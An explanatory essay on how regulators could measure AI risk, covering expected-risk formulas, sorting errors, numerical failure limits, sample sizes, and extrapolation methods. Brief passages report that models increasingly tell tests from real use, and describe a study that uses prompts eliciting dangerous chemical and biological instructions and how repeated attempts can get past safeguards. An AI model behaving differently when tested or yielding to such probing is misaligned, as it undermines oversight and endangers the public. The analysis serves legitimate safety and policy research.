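# Measuring the Risk of AI Systems, and Why Regulation Needs a Measurable Target

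## What a regulator has to measure, and why

Risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) sets stricter legal requirements for AI systems that could do more harm, and lighter requirements or none for the rest. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which bans a few uses, sets strict requirements for those it lists as high-risk and leaves most others alone. Lawmakers borrowed the idea from environmental, health and product-safety law, where inspectors can often measure the thing that the law limits. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) give the example of refrigerators. US law limits how many kilowatt-hours a refrigerator of a given capacity may use in a year. A laboratory can test whether a refrigerator meets that limit, but nobody has yet developed a comparable test for the risk of an AI system.

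People who doubt that risk-based rules can work for AI make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Risk-based rules treat AI systems differently according to the risk each one poses.
2. To apply such rules, a regulator has to know which systems are risky, and how risky.
3. Present methods cannot show this across all the uses of a system or over the whole of its life, because tests before release cover a small share of real use and systems keep changing afterwards.
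4. So a regulator can properly judge neither the systems nor the rules.

Step 1 is close to a definition. Step 3 has wide support, including from researchers who want more regulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, says that developers cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

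Steps 2 and 4 are easier to dispute. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) distinguishes at least four kinds of risk regulation. Only one, the cost-and-probability style that US agencies developed between the 1960s and the 1980s, is heavily quantitative. The others are public review of a project's likely effects (as in US environmental law), the British practice of focusing inspections where risk looks greatest, and management standards that a company applies to itself. An agency can check that a company followed a management standard without quantifying anything, but this measures only the company's conduct, and the link from conduct to harm is still a guess. Kaminski also warns that risk regulation of every kind works best on quantifiable problems and can make policy choices look like technical ones.

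Step 4 depends on what "properly" means. A regulator with only partial evidence can still learn that one system is worse than another, or that some risk is below a certain level. How much the missing evidence matters depends on what the regulator wants the measurement for.

### Sorting, verifying, appraising

Regulators need measurement for three jobs, and each takes different evidence.

Sorting means deciding which systems a rule covers. It requires comparing thousands of products, some of which do not exist when the legislature writes the rule, so the method has to be cheap and will probably be crude. That may be tolerable if the regulator can correct mistakes later.

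A regulator can verify that a particular system meets a requirement only if the rule has a measurable target, a quantity that someone can observe well enough to tell compliance from breach. In 2022, Piorkowski and colleagues found that AI rules and proposals almost never contained one. The rules and proposals specified which processes developers should follow and document, but not what values the results should reach. New York City's law on AI in hiring came closer than most because it required an independent audit for disparate impact (a difference in how a tool treats groups of applicants) and made employers publish the result. But it set no threshold for passing, so even a large disparity did not in itself breach the law.

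Appraising means finding out whether a whole framework reduces harm. For this, a regulator needs data on outcomes and some idea of what would have happened without the rule. Evidence is scarcest here. Bengio and colleagues report that little is known about how well AI risk management practices work in the real world, partly because incident reporting and monitoring are patchy.

Success at one job does not guarantee success at the others. An agency could correctly verify that 500 companies had each filed the required test report and still not know whether anyone was safer.

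### What goes into a risk

An *AI model* is a trained network. An *AI system* is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters, interface and setting of use, so a homework helper and a bank's fraud detection tool are two different systems even if they use the same model. An *evaluation* is any structured test of what a model or system can do or tends to do. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. *Pre-deployment evaluation* happens before release, and *post-deployment monitoring* measures a system in real use.

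A *hazard* is a property of a system that could cause harm, whether or not it ever does. *Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, for a given system in a given use. A chatbot's ability to write convincing scam emails is a hazard. The risk depends on who has access to the chatbot, what they ask for, and how many recipients fall for the result. Most existing tests look at hazards. *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 review of measures for responsible AI, turned up no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users went on to experience. (*Measuring What Matters* (2025) does count such measures as useful for spotting hazards.)

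Standards define "risk" differently. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the general standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects, whereas the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 ties it to the probability and severity of harm to people. The AI Act's definition follows the safety tradition but doesn't say how to calculate risk. According to Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has not presented a specific method for doing so, either in its original impact assessment or in its later guidelines.

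The simplest reading that Gasiola and colleagues discuss is expected risk: list every harmful event, multiply its probability by its severity, and add up the products. An AI system meets very different situations, so it helps to split each probability by the context in which the harm would happen. For a system $s$ this gives

$$R(s) = \sum_{c} P(c) \times P(H \mid c, s) \times S(c)$$

Here $c$ is a context of use (a kind of user with a kind of request in a kind of setting), $P(c)$ is the share of the system's use that falls in that context, $P(H \mid c, s)$ is the probability that the system causes harm there, and $S(c)$ is how severe the harm would be. The contexts must not overlap, and together they must cover everything people do with the system. The result is the expected harm per use.

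Suppose a health chatbot gets routine questions in 99% of its conversations, where the chance of harm is 1 in 100,000 and the severity is 1 on some agreed scale. In the other 1%, someone describes an emergency, the chance of harm is 1 in 100, and the severity is 100. The routine conversations contribute about 0.00001 to the total risk and the emergencies contribute 0.01, so emergencies account for about 99.9% of it. If a hospital then links to the chatbot from its emergency page and the share of emergencies rises to 3%, the risk triples, even though the model and its score on any benchmark are unchanged.

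A laboratory can observe only part of this. It cannot observe $P(c)$, the mix of uses, which must be forecast before release and afterwards comes from usage records that the company holds. Testers can partly estimate $P(H \mid c, s)$ by imitating a context and counting bad outputs, but whether a bad output leads to harm also depends on what the person does with it and whether someone, such as a nurse, catches the mistake. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which draws on workshops that the Commission's AI Office convened, likewise states that to be informative about risk, an evaluation must account for how people reach the model, what platform it runs on, and how its output could lead to harm.

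Severity also cannot be measured in a laboratory. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continuous estimation of AI risk, points out that the same behaviour may hurt one user far more than another. Severity also needs a unit. Money works tolerably for damage to property, but the Commission said in its impact assessment that it could not quantify the effect on fundamental rights, at least in money, although an EU court has since valued the unlawful transfer of one person's data at €400. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by seriousness where no unit fits. A ranking is enough for some sorting, but it cannot be used in the formula because a rank cannot be multiplied by a probability.

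The list of contexts may also be incomplete. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and the sum leaves out any context missing from the list, even if harm occurs there.

Whoever calculates the probability of harm has considerable room to choose the answer. Suppose each conversation with a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm. If the system holds ten million conversations a year and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one harm that year is above 99.99%. Both figures are correct, and the AI Act does not specify which one counts as "the probability". A company can also collect little data, observe no harm, and report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues call such practices "risk hacking" and recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations at once.

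They also object to the formula as a reading of the law. A very rare catastrophe can average out to a small number, yet the AI Act prohibits some practices however unlikely the harm. They read the Act as putting severity before probability. If that is right, the formula helps show what a regulator would need to know but is a poor substitute for the legal test.

### A thousand systems, fifty of them dangerous

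Suppose 50 of the 1,000 AI systems on the market are dangerous, meaning their risk exceeds the level the authority has decided to tolerate. (Real systems do not divide so neatly, since one system may be safe in one setting and dangerous in another.) A sorting rule flags 80% of the dangerous systems for extra scrutiny, along with 10% of the other 950 by mistake. It therefore flags 40 dangerous systems and 95 acceptable ones, 135 in all, and misses the other 10 dangerous ones. About 30% of the flagged systems are dangerous, compared with about 1.2% of the 865 unflagged ones.

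All of those figures depend on knowing that there are 50 dangerous systems and which ones they are. The regulator does not know that. The regulator sees 1,000 systems and 135 flags. If $D$ is the number of dangerous systems, $t$ the share of them that the rule catches and $f$ the share of acceptable systems it flags by mistake, then

$$135 = t \times D + f \times (1000 - D)$$

which is one equation with three unknowns. Very different situations satisfy it:

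| Dangerous systems on the market | Dangerous systems flagged | Acceptable systems flagged | Dangerous systems missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 (80%) | 95 (10%) | 10 |
| 200 | 80 (40%) | 55 (6.9%) | 120 |
| 200 | 27 (13.5%) | 108 (13.5%) | 173 |

The rule in the bottom row does no better than choosing at random, but to the regulator it looks the same as the rule in the top row.

Inspecting the flagged systems gives a regulator only part of the information it needs. If inspectors examine all 135, make no mistakes, and find that 40 are dangerous, the regulator knows what share of the flags were right. It still doesn't know the catch rate, which is 80% if 10 dangerous systems slipped through and 20% if 160 did. To find out, inspectors would have to sample the unflagged systems too. If 10 of those 865 systems are dangerous, a random sample of 100 has about a 29% chance of containing none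 of them. Inspectors would also need a way to tell whether each sampled system is dangerous without relying on the rule being tested. In step 3 of their argument, the sceptics claim that inspectors often lack such a method for AI.

The same gap prevents legislators from comparing rules. A rival rule that sounds stricter catches 60% of the 50 dangerous systems and flags only 2% of the rest. It flags 49 systems, 30 of them dangerous, and misses the other 20 dangerous ones. Choosing the original rule over the rival means catching 10 more dangerous systems and burdening 76 more acceptable ones, and legislators could reasonably disagree about whether that is worth it. But legislators who see only that one rule flags 135 systems and the other flags 49 cannot identify this trade-off, because the additional flags might reflect more dangerous systems caught or just more acceptable systems flagged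 by mistake.

### How people compare frameworks today

Nobody has catch rates for AI laws, so people mostly compare what the laws contain. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed recent attempt. It covers all of a government's official AI instruments (statutes, strategies, guidance, budgets) at a fixed date and sets out 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, the rights of users, and economic and social benefit. An assessor breaks each criterion into parts, scores each part from 1 (no provision) to 5 (a fully specified provision), and cites the text behind the score. Each category makes up 20% of the total.

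Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet used the framework to score any country as a whole. They illustrate it only with legal force. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act are binding statutes and would each get a 5, while Singapore's main governance framework, which is detailed but voluntary, would get a 2.

The method usefully prevents an assessor from picking a country's most flattering document, and requires them to distinguish "we found no such provision" from "we could not tell". But the score leaves out everything in the table above. Two countries could adopt the two rival rules and get the same score if they drafted them equally clearly and funded their agencies equally well. The measurability criterion gives credit for naming a baseline, an indicator and a body to publish results, so a legislature can earn points by promising to measure something. Because the categories are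 weighted equally, moving from 1 to 5 on economic and social benefit raises the total by 0.8 points, as much as the same move on safety. This is why Prabhakar and colleagues tell readers to start with the category scores.

They acknowledge that a high score is not evidence of enforcement, compliance or better safety, and that connecting scores with outcomes would require years of data on incidents and enforcement, plus a study design that can separate cause from coincidence. Some wider indices go a little further. The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 135 countries and jurisdictions, includes evidence about implementation. That evidence is closer to practice, but an agency can diligently apply a rule that does no good.

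### From a request for data to doubts about the instruments

Calls for governments to measure AI predate the current laws. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that officials lacked detailed and timely information about AI, and that governments should build their own capacity to get it. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as doing so repeatedly. They wanted both because developers frequently update AI systems, so a system that conforms to a rule in spring may not by autumn.

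Whittlestone and Clark were fairly confident that it could be done, and their main example was facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project showed that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and in 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred such systems and found large demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark proposed running audits like these continuously rather than as one-offs. Facial recognition is a good example but an easy one, because a face-matching system has one task with a right answer. They also assumed that governments would examine products as an ordinary customer could, with no privileged access to company information. Governments would then be unable to observe the mix of uses, which is part of the formula.

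General-purpose systems, which write, code and advise on almost anything, made the problem harder. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, was published in January 2025. Later that year, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) called for better metrology, the science of measurement, so that developers and regulators would need smaller safety margins. In the second edition of the safety report, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described an "evaluation gap" between test results before release and behaviour in use, and an "evidence dilemma" for governments that must act before the evidence is available. They also reported that reliable testing before release had become harder since the first edition, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

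The request has hardly changed since 2021. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) again urges governments to track what AI can do, but acknowledges that work on how AI could cause harm is at an early stage and that benchmarks often miss important abilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop of 22 experts, says more bluntly that without standard methods, regulators have only qualitative descriptions and competing approaches. In 2021 the complaint was mainly that governments were not collecting the data, but by 2026 many specialists also doubted the methods used to measure risk.

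There are five views on what regulators should do in the meantime. Some people would write an acceptable failure rate into the rules and test every system against it, as other safety-critical industries do. Others hold that no feasible amount of testing can certify a system that learned its behaviour from data, and that regulators should demand a different kind of assurance. Legislators have often preferred proxies for risk that are easy to observe, such as the field of use, the computing power used for training or the size of the company. A fourth group would regulate the developer by requiring each company to have and follow a sound procedure for managing risk. A fifth would rely mainly on evidence gathered after release, through incident reports and continuing measurement, backed by the power to withdraw a system that turns out badly.

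## Setting an acceptable failure rate and testing against it

The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST all call for safe systems, but none of them defines "safe" numerically. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, contrast this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than $10^{-9}$, or one in a billion, per hour of operation. They argue that regulators can demand a numerical limit for neural networks too, since engineers can work to one for a machine as complicated as an airliner.

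Under the proposal, a public authority first sets the highest failure probability it will accept and the range of inputs over which that limit applies (for a car's camera, perhaps images with up to a certain amount of glare). A statistical test then puts an upper bound on the system's true failure rate over those inputs. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than the limit.

An acceptable failure rate would give regulators the measurable target they need for verification. The authority has to decide in public how much failure is tolerable, which developers now mostly decide in private when they judge a product ready to ship. Levy and Perl compare the decision to setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some deaths in exchange for mobility. An outside body can run the test without seeing the network's internals, and anyone who repeats it with the same limit and range of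 inputs can confirm or overturn the certificate. Process documents cannot be checked this way because they contain no figure for how often the system fails.

The first stage is political, and Levy and Perl concede that no major jurisdiction has carried it out. Many uses of AI have no accident record from which to derive a limit. A strict limit also has drawbacks. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that self-driving cars released before they are fully ready might improve faster and save more lives overall, although the public reaction to a crash could stop the industry. The authority also has to define a failure before it can limit how often it happens. Levy and Perl leave fairness and explainability to other rules, which is probably wise, because Piorkowski and colleagues count more than 70 metrics for fairness alone.

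### RoMA and gRoMA, step by step

For the second stage, Levy and Perl rely on two existing tools, both of which Levy helped to develop. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, introduced the basic one. It works on classifiers, networks that assign each input one of a fixed list of labels and give every label a confidence score. RoMA estimates how often small random changes to an input, such as a scratched lens might cause, would produce a confidently wrong label. For a single photograph it goes like this:

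1. Make about 1,000 altered copies of the photograph, changing no pixel by more than a fixed amount.
2. Run each copy through the network and record the highest confidence score that any wrong label receives.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If they do not, apply a standard rescaling called the Box-Cox transformation and check again. If they still do not, stop without an answer.
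4. Use the average and spread of the scores to calculate how much of the bell curve lies above a chosen threshold, such as 60% confidence. That share is the estimated failure rate.

Wrong labels below the threshold do not count as failures, on the reasoning that a safety-critical system would warn its operator when its confidence was that low. (Levy and Perl use the letter δ both for this threshold and for the authority's limit on failures, which are different quantities.)

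In one example from Levy and Katz, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The 0.60 threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. About 96% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the estimated failure rate was about 4%.

The bell curve lets RoMA estimate failure rates with little computation. When failures are too rare to count, RoMA uses how close the copies came to failing and extends the curve from there. This extrapolation is also the method's weakest point. For an estimate of $10^{-9}$, the threshold has to lie six standard deviations above the average, but the highest of 1,000 scores will typically be only a little over three above it. The normality check in step 3 covers only the range where there are scores. A slightly different curve (a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same spread) would usually pass the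 same check, but about 400 times as much of it lies beyond six standard deviations.

RoMA examines one image at a time, but a regulator wants to know about a whole category, such as all images of pedestrians. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends the method to categories. It samples images from one category, discards any that the network gets wrong, runs RoMA on the rest and averages the results. It then calculates a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

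They tried it with 100 images per category on a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object in small photographs. The estimated share of altered copies that the network handled acceptably ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. Each category took less than 21 minutes.

The margin of error on those scores was five percentage points, so the result for aeroplanes supports a failure rate of at most about 5%, which is some 50 million times the aviation limit. If individual scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality with 100 images allows up to a 61% chance that the true average is more than five points worse than the estimate. The gRoMA team got a much lower figure by assuming that scores stay within five standard deviations of their average, and they estimated the standard deviation from the same data.

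Discarding the images that the network gets wrong matters more in practice. This network had a test accuracy of 93.7%, so it mislabelled about 6% of unaltered photographs, and none of those errors lowers the score. Levy and Perl also exclude such errors when they apply the method to automatic braking. A camera that regularly missed pedestrians in good conditions could in principle earn a certificate, as long as it reliably kept recognising the pedestrians it had already recognised. A regulator would have to limit the ordinary error rate separately.

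### The validation and the braking example

Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates came within 1% of mathematically exact answers, and they mention the small networks behind ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The experiment, in *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), supports a weaker claim. It compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the space of possible inputs until it can classify every region as safe or unsafe. Exact Count gives the true failure rate but is very slow, and *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), which introduced it, acknowledges that it struggles with real-world problems.

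Exact Count finished on six small artificial networks, and RoMA's estimates for those networks were within about one percentage point of the exact answers. On all five ACAS Xu networks, Exact Count ran for 24 hours without finishing. RoMA took less than 16 minutes for each and estimated failure rates between 0.8% and 2.8%, but there were no exact answers to compare these with.

The six networks on which the comparison worked had true failure rates between 10.6% and 95.4%. An error of one percentage point is tolerable at those rates, but it is ten million times larger than a failure rate of $10^{-9}$. On the most reliable of the six, RoMA estimated a failure rate of 9.64% when the true rate was 10.60%, an understatement of about a tenth. The experiment doesn't show whether RoMA is accurate for failures that happen once in a million inputs, which are the ones for which a regulator would most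 need it.

The braking example is a plan for a test. Levy and Perl take an automatic emergency braking system, adopt the limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, and divide it among three causes of failure: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise in the sensor. The limit then becomes a budget:

$$\sum_i w_i \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{condition } i) \leq 10^{-9}$$

where $w_i$ is the share of operating time in which condition $i$ occurs. They give no values for glare or scratches, so suppose that glare affects 1% of driving hours and scratches 0.1%, while noise is always present. The authority could then allow a failure probability of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ under noise, $3 \times 10^{-8}$ under glare and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ under scratches, which add up to exactly $10^{-9}$ after weighting. This is a sensible way to turn one intimidating number into several less intimidating ones,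 and it shows engineers where improvement would help most.

But Levy and Perl report no sample size, measured failure rate or certificate for any actual braking system. They call the example a proof of concept and list a full trial as future work. RoMA also gives a probability per image, whereas the limit is per hour. A camera that supplies ten images a second supplies 36,000 an hour, so if a single wrong image counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. Real braking systems can combine many images before acting, which relaxes the limit per image, but someone would have to work out by how much.

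### How many trials a number takes

Testers can avoid the bell curve altogether by running the system many times and counting failures. The arithmetic is short. If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

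$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below $10^{-4}$ takes 30,000 such trials, and $10^{-9}$ takes three billion. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the tester needs over 50% more trials to establish the same limit.

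To have a good chance of passing, a developer also needs a system whose true failure rate is well below the limit. A system with a true rate of exactly $10^{-4}$ has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure, while one with a rate of $10^{-5}$ has a 74% chance.

The same arithmetic means that testers need relatively few trials to catch a bad system. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. A regulator with a modest budget could therefore use a numerical limit to reject poor systems long before it could certify excellent ones. This may be the most practical argument for having a limit.

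Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl propose for the final bound, needs far more data. For results between 0 and 1, it guarantees with 95% confidence that the sample average is within a margin $t$ of the truth if

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2t^2} \approx \frac{1.84}{t^2}$$

A margin of $10^{-4}$ requires about 184 million samples, some 6,000 times as many as the counting rule requires. The formula has to hold for any set of results in that range, however widely they vary, so it doesn't make use of the fact that failures are rare. Levy and Perl write that developers can use it to calculate in advance the sample size for a limit of $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence. They do not do the calculation, which gives about $2.6 \times 10^{18}$ samples. At a million samples a second, the test would take roughly 84,000 years.

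They acknowledge that the inequality is conservative, and a different bound would fix much of this. The counting rule already does so for simple pass-or-fail trials. The table compares the inequality and the counting rule at 95% confidence, and shows how many failures each rate would mean for a service with a billion uses a day.

| Failure rate to show | Clean trials by counting | Samples by Hoeffding | Failures a day at a billion uses |
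|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 184 million | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.84 trillion | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1.84 quintillion | 1 |

At a billion uses a day, a one-in-a-million failure rate means 1,000 failures every day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the type of failure. It would be acceptable for wrong film recommendations but not for dangerous drug doses. To expect fewer than one failure a year, the rate would have to be below about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$, and showing that would take over a trillion trials without a failure.

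Three billion trials are feasible for software, since they would take 35 days at 1,000 a second. The difficulty is finding three billion independent, realistic inputs and knowing the right answer to each. If an automated grader wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, it will produce 300,000 false alarms, and someone will have to sort through them to find out whether there was a real failure.

In the physical world, it is hard to run enough trials. Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they found that cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure to show with 95% confidence that they match a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which agrees with the $3/n$ rule. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles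 an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. *Driving to Safety*, also by Kalra and Paddock, puts the requirement for some comparisons at hundreds of billions of miles and concludes that test-driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

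Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure rate fell steeply over the first few fixes, but the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. The same doubt applies to any plan to make an AI system safe by having several similar models check one another.

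### What aviation does with its number

Aviation derived its $10^{-9}$ limit from a safety target for the whole aircraft, not by testing software a billion times. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per ten million hours. Assuming a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or $10^{-9}$ per hour. The limit applies to a failure condition of the aircraft as a whole, and designers usually meet it by combining several protections. The European guidance document *AMJ 25.1309* lists backup systems among these protections and warns that one design principle alone is seldom adequate.

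The regulators do not ask for a measured failure rate for software design errors. In reply to comments from Airbus, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, said that it translates "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process when it deals with development errors. Holloway (2015), in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, quotes DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, which gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods "do not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

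Regulators sometimes do without a numerical failure target for hardware too. The US aviation regulator's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), exempts evacuation equipment from the usual probability analysis because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities. The agency instead requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations.

The general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, also recognises that this can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly judged that only claims of relatively modest reliability can be justified scientifically.

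Levy and Perl know that aircraft software is approved mainly through inspection of its requirements and code. They propose sampling because nobody can inspect the learned weights of a neural network in the same way. That is a fair reason to try another method, but it means they borrow aviation's number without the methods aviation uses to support it. Aviation's record is evidence that a numerical limit can organise the design of a whole machine, but much weaker evidence that a regulator can test a learned component against $10^{-9}$.

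For critical software, Butler and Finelli saw a choice between lowering the requirement to a testable level and giving up on showing by experiment that the software meets it. Lowering the requirement looks more promising for AI than it did for flight control. Many AI systems do jobs in which a failure rate of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ would be a real improvement on current practice, and tests can measure rates that low.

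### Where a certificate could mislead

Every calculation so far assumes that the trials resemble real use. If testers tried the health chatbot from earlier only on routine conversations, and not on the 1% that are emergencies, they would estimate that it causes harm in one conversation in 100,000. The true rate is about eleven times higher. Sampling both kinds of conversation in their real proportions would fix this, if someone knows those proportions. gRoMA likewise depends on an expert to supply representative images. Some critics argue that no test sample can represent how a learned system will behave in future.

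The trials also have to be independent. If testers make 1,000 altered copies of each of 100 photographs, they run the network 100,000 times but on only 100 scenes. Levy and Perl acknowledge a related danger, that random sampling could miss a narrow region of inputs where the system fails catastrophically, leading testers to certify an unsafe system.

RoMA's assumption that scores follow a normal distribution does not always hold for language models. Levy and colleagues tested RoMA on two versions of a model that labels film-review sentences as positive or negative. When they swapped words for similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences in one version and 75% in the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores failed the normality check even after rescaling. The estimates were still good (94.44% against a true 94.61% for the better version), which suggests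 that the method can work where its guarantee does not hold. They could calculate the true figure only because a sentence has few enough possible single-letter typos to test them all.

For such cases Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the scores meet RoMA's statistical assumptions, for instance by certifying word swaps instead of typing errors. The resulting certificate would be valid, but it wouldn't cover the typing errors people make. A regulator should choose which inputs to certify based on how people use the system, even if the scores then don't meet those assumptions. These models also had only two possible labels and 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A chatbot that writes free text has no short list of wrong labels for RoMA to score.

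By design, the method does not cover deliberate misuse. Levy and Katz assume that disturbances happen at random, which is reasonable for a scratched lens but not for a person trying to get bomb-making instructions. Suppose one wording in a billion gets past a chatbot's safeguards. Random testing will almost certainly miss it, but a determined user looking for weaknesses may find it and post it online, making it much more common among the inputs the chatbot receives. By the same $3/n$ rule, an attacker who repeats a request that succeeds one time in 1,000 has a 95% chance of success within 3,000 attempts.

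Finally, testing must start again after an update. In a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion and says it holds only if the system and the way people use it stay the same. Levy and Perl accept that a material update or a change of use requires a new certificate, but reply that their test is automatic and easy to repeat. That is a good answer for an image classifier, but not for a car that needs 275 million miles of test driving. AI systems can also change after release in ways that make it hard to notice that they need a new test.

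### Reaching small rates with fewer trials

People who favour numerical limits have three main replies to the sample-size problem. Each brings in information from outside the count of failures.

One way to estimate the rate of rare failures is to extrapolate from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used prompts designed to get Anthropic's Claude models to explain how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each prompt they calculated the probability of a harmful output, which can be well above zero even if the model refuses in every trial. Instead of fitting a bell curve to all the results, they took the ten highest probabilities in a small test set, rescaled them so that they should fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extended the line. This method is based on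 extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time for misuse and 72% of the time across all settings. They also fitted a normal curve to all the rescaled probabilities, which is close to what RoMA does with confidence scores. That method underestimated the highest risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the method that used only the ten highest values. In forecasts of how often a prompt would exceed a set danger threshold, the normal curve was typically wrong by a factor of several thousand and the other method by a factor of about six or seven. This is probably the best available evidence on whether a normal curve can be trusted far from the data, and it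 is discouraging for RoMA, although RoMA uses different scores on different tasks.

A forecast within a factor of ten would help a developer decide whether to release a model, but it is a poor basis for a certificate. A certificate is supposed to give an upper bound, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses a day means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, and did not study what happens when real users ask different things or when attackers adapt.

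Expert judgement can also reduce the amount of testing needed. A risk model breaks a harm into a chain of steps, and experts estimate the probabilities of the steps that a laboratory cannot measure. Suppose the authority will accept one serious harm per million uses, and experts judge that only one bad output in 1,000 leads to such a harm, because most users ignore it or someone catches the mistake. The system then needs a bad-output rate below one in 1,000, and showing this takes 3,000 clean trials instead of three million.

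The saving is justified only if the experts' estimate is accurate. If the true figure is one bad output in 50, a system that only just meets the limit causes 20 times the accepted harm, and the test would not reveal this. Errors multiply in longer chains. If four estimated steps are each too low by a factor of three, the final figure is too low by a factor of 81. The workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* found no standard method for building such models, so two competent teams could currently give a regulator very different answers about the same system. Even so, a written chain of estimates lets critics see which step they disagree with, and incident data can later correct the estimates.

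The third reply is Bayesian. The regulator starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. In a simple version, the starting belief counts as $m$ clean trials. After $n$ more clean trials, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below about $3/(m+n)$. This helps with the problem of updates. If an earlier version ran cleanly two million times, and the regulator thinks a tenth of that evidence carries over to the new version, then 100,000 new clean trials give a bound of $3/300{,}000$, or $10^{-5}$. Without the earlier evidence, the same trials would give $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

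*CENTRY* is a much more elaborate proposal of this kind. It treats risk as a set of slowly changing hidden quantities, one each for a system's data, hardware and models. Its software predicts how the monitored system will interact with its surroundings, measures how far the system's actual behaviour departs from the prediction, and revises its estimate of which component is responsible. Each component has a risk budget, and when a component's estimated risk rises, the software changes how the system uses it. The proposal includes proofs that total risk stays within budget under stated assumptions.

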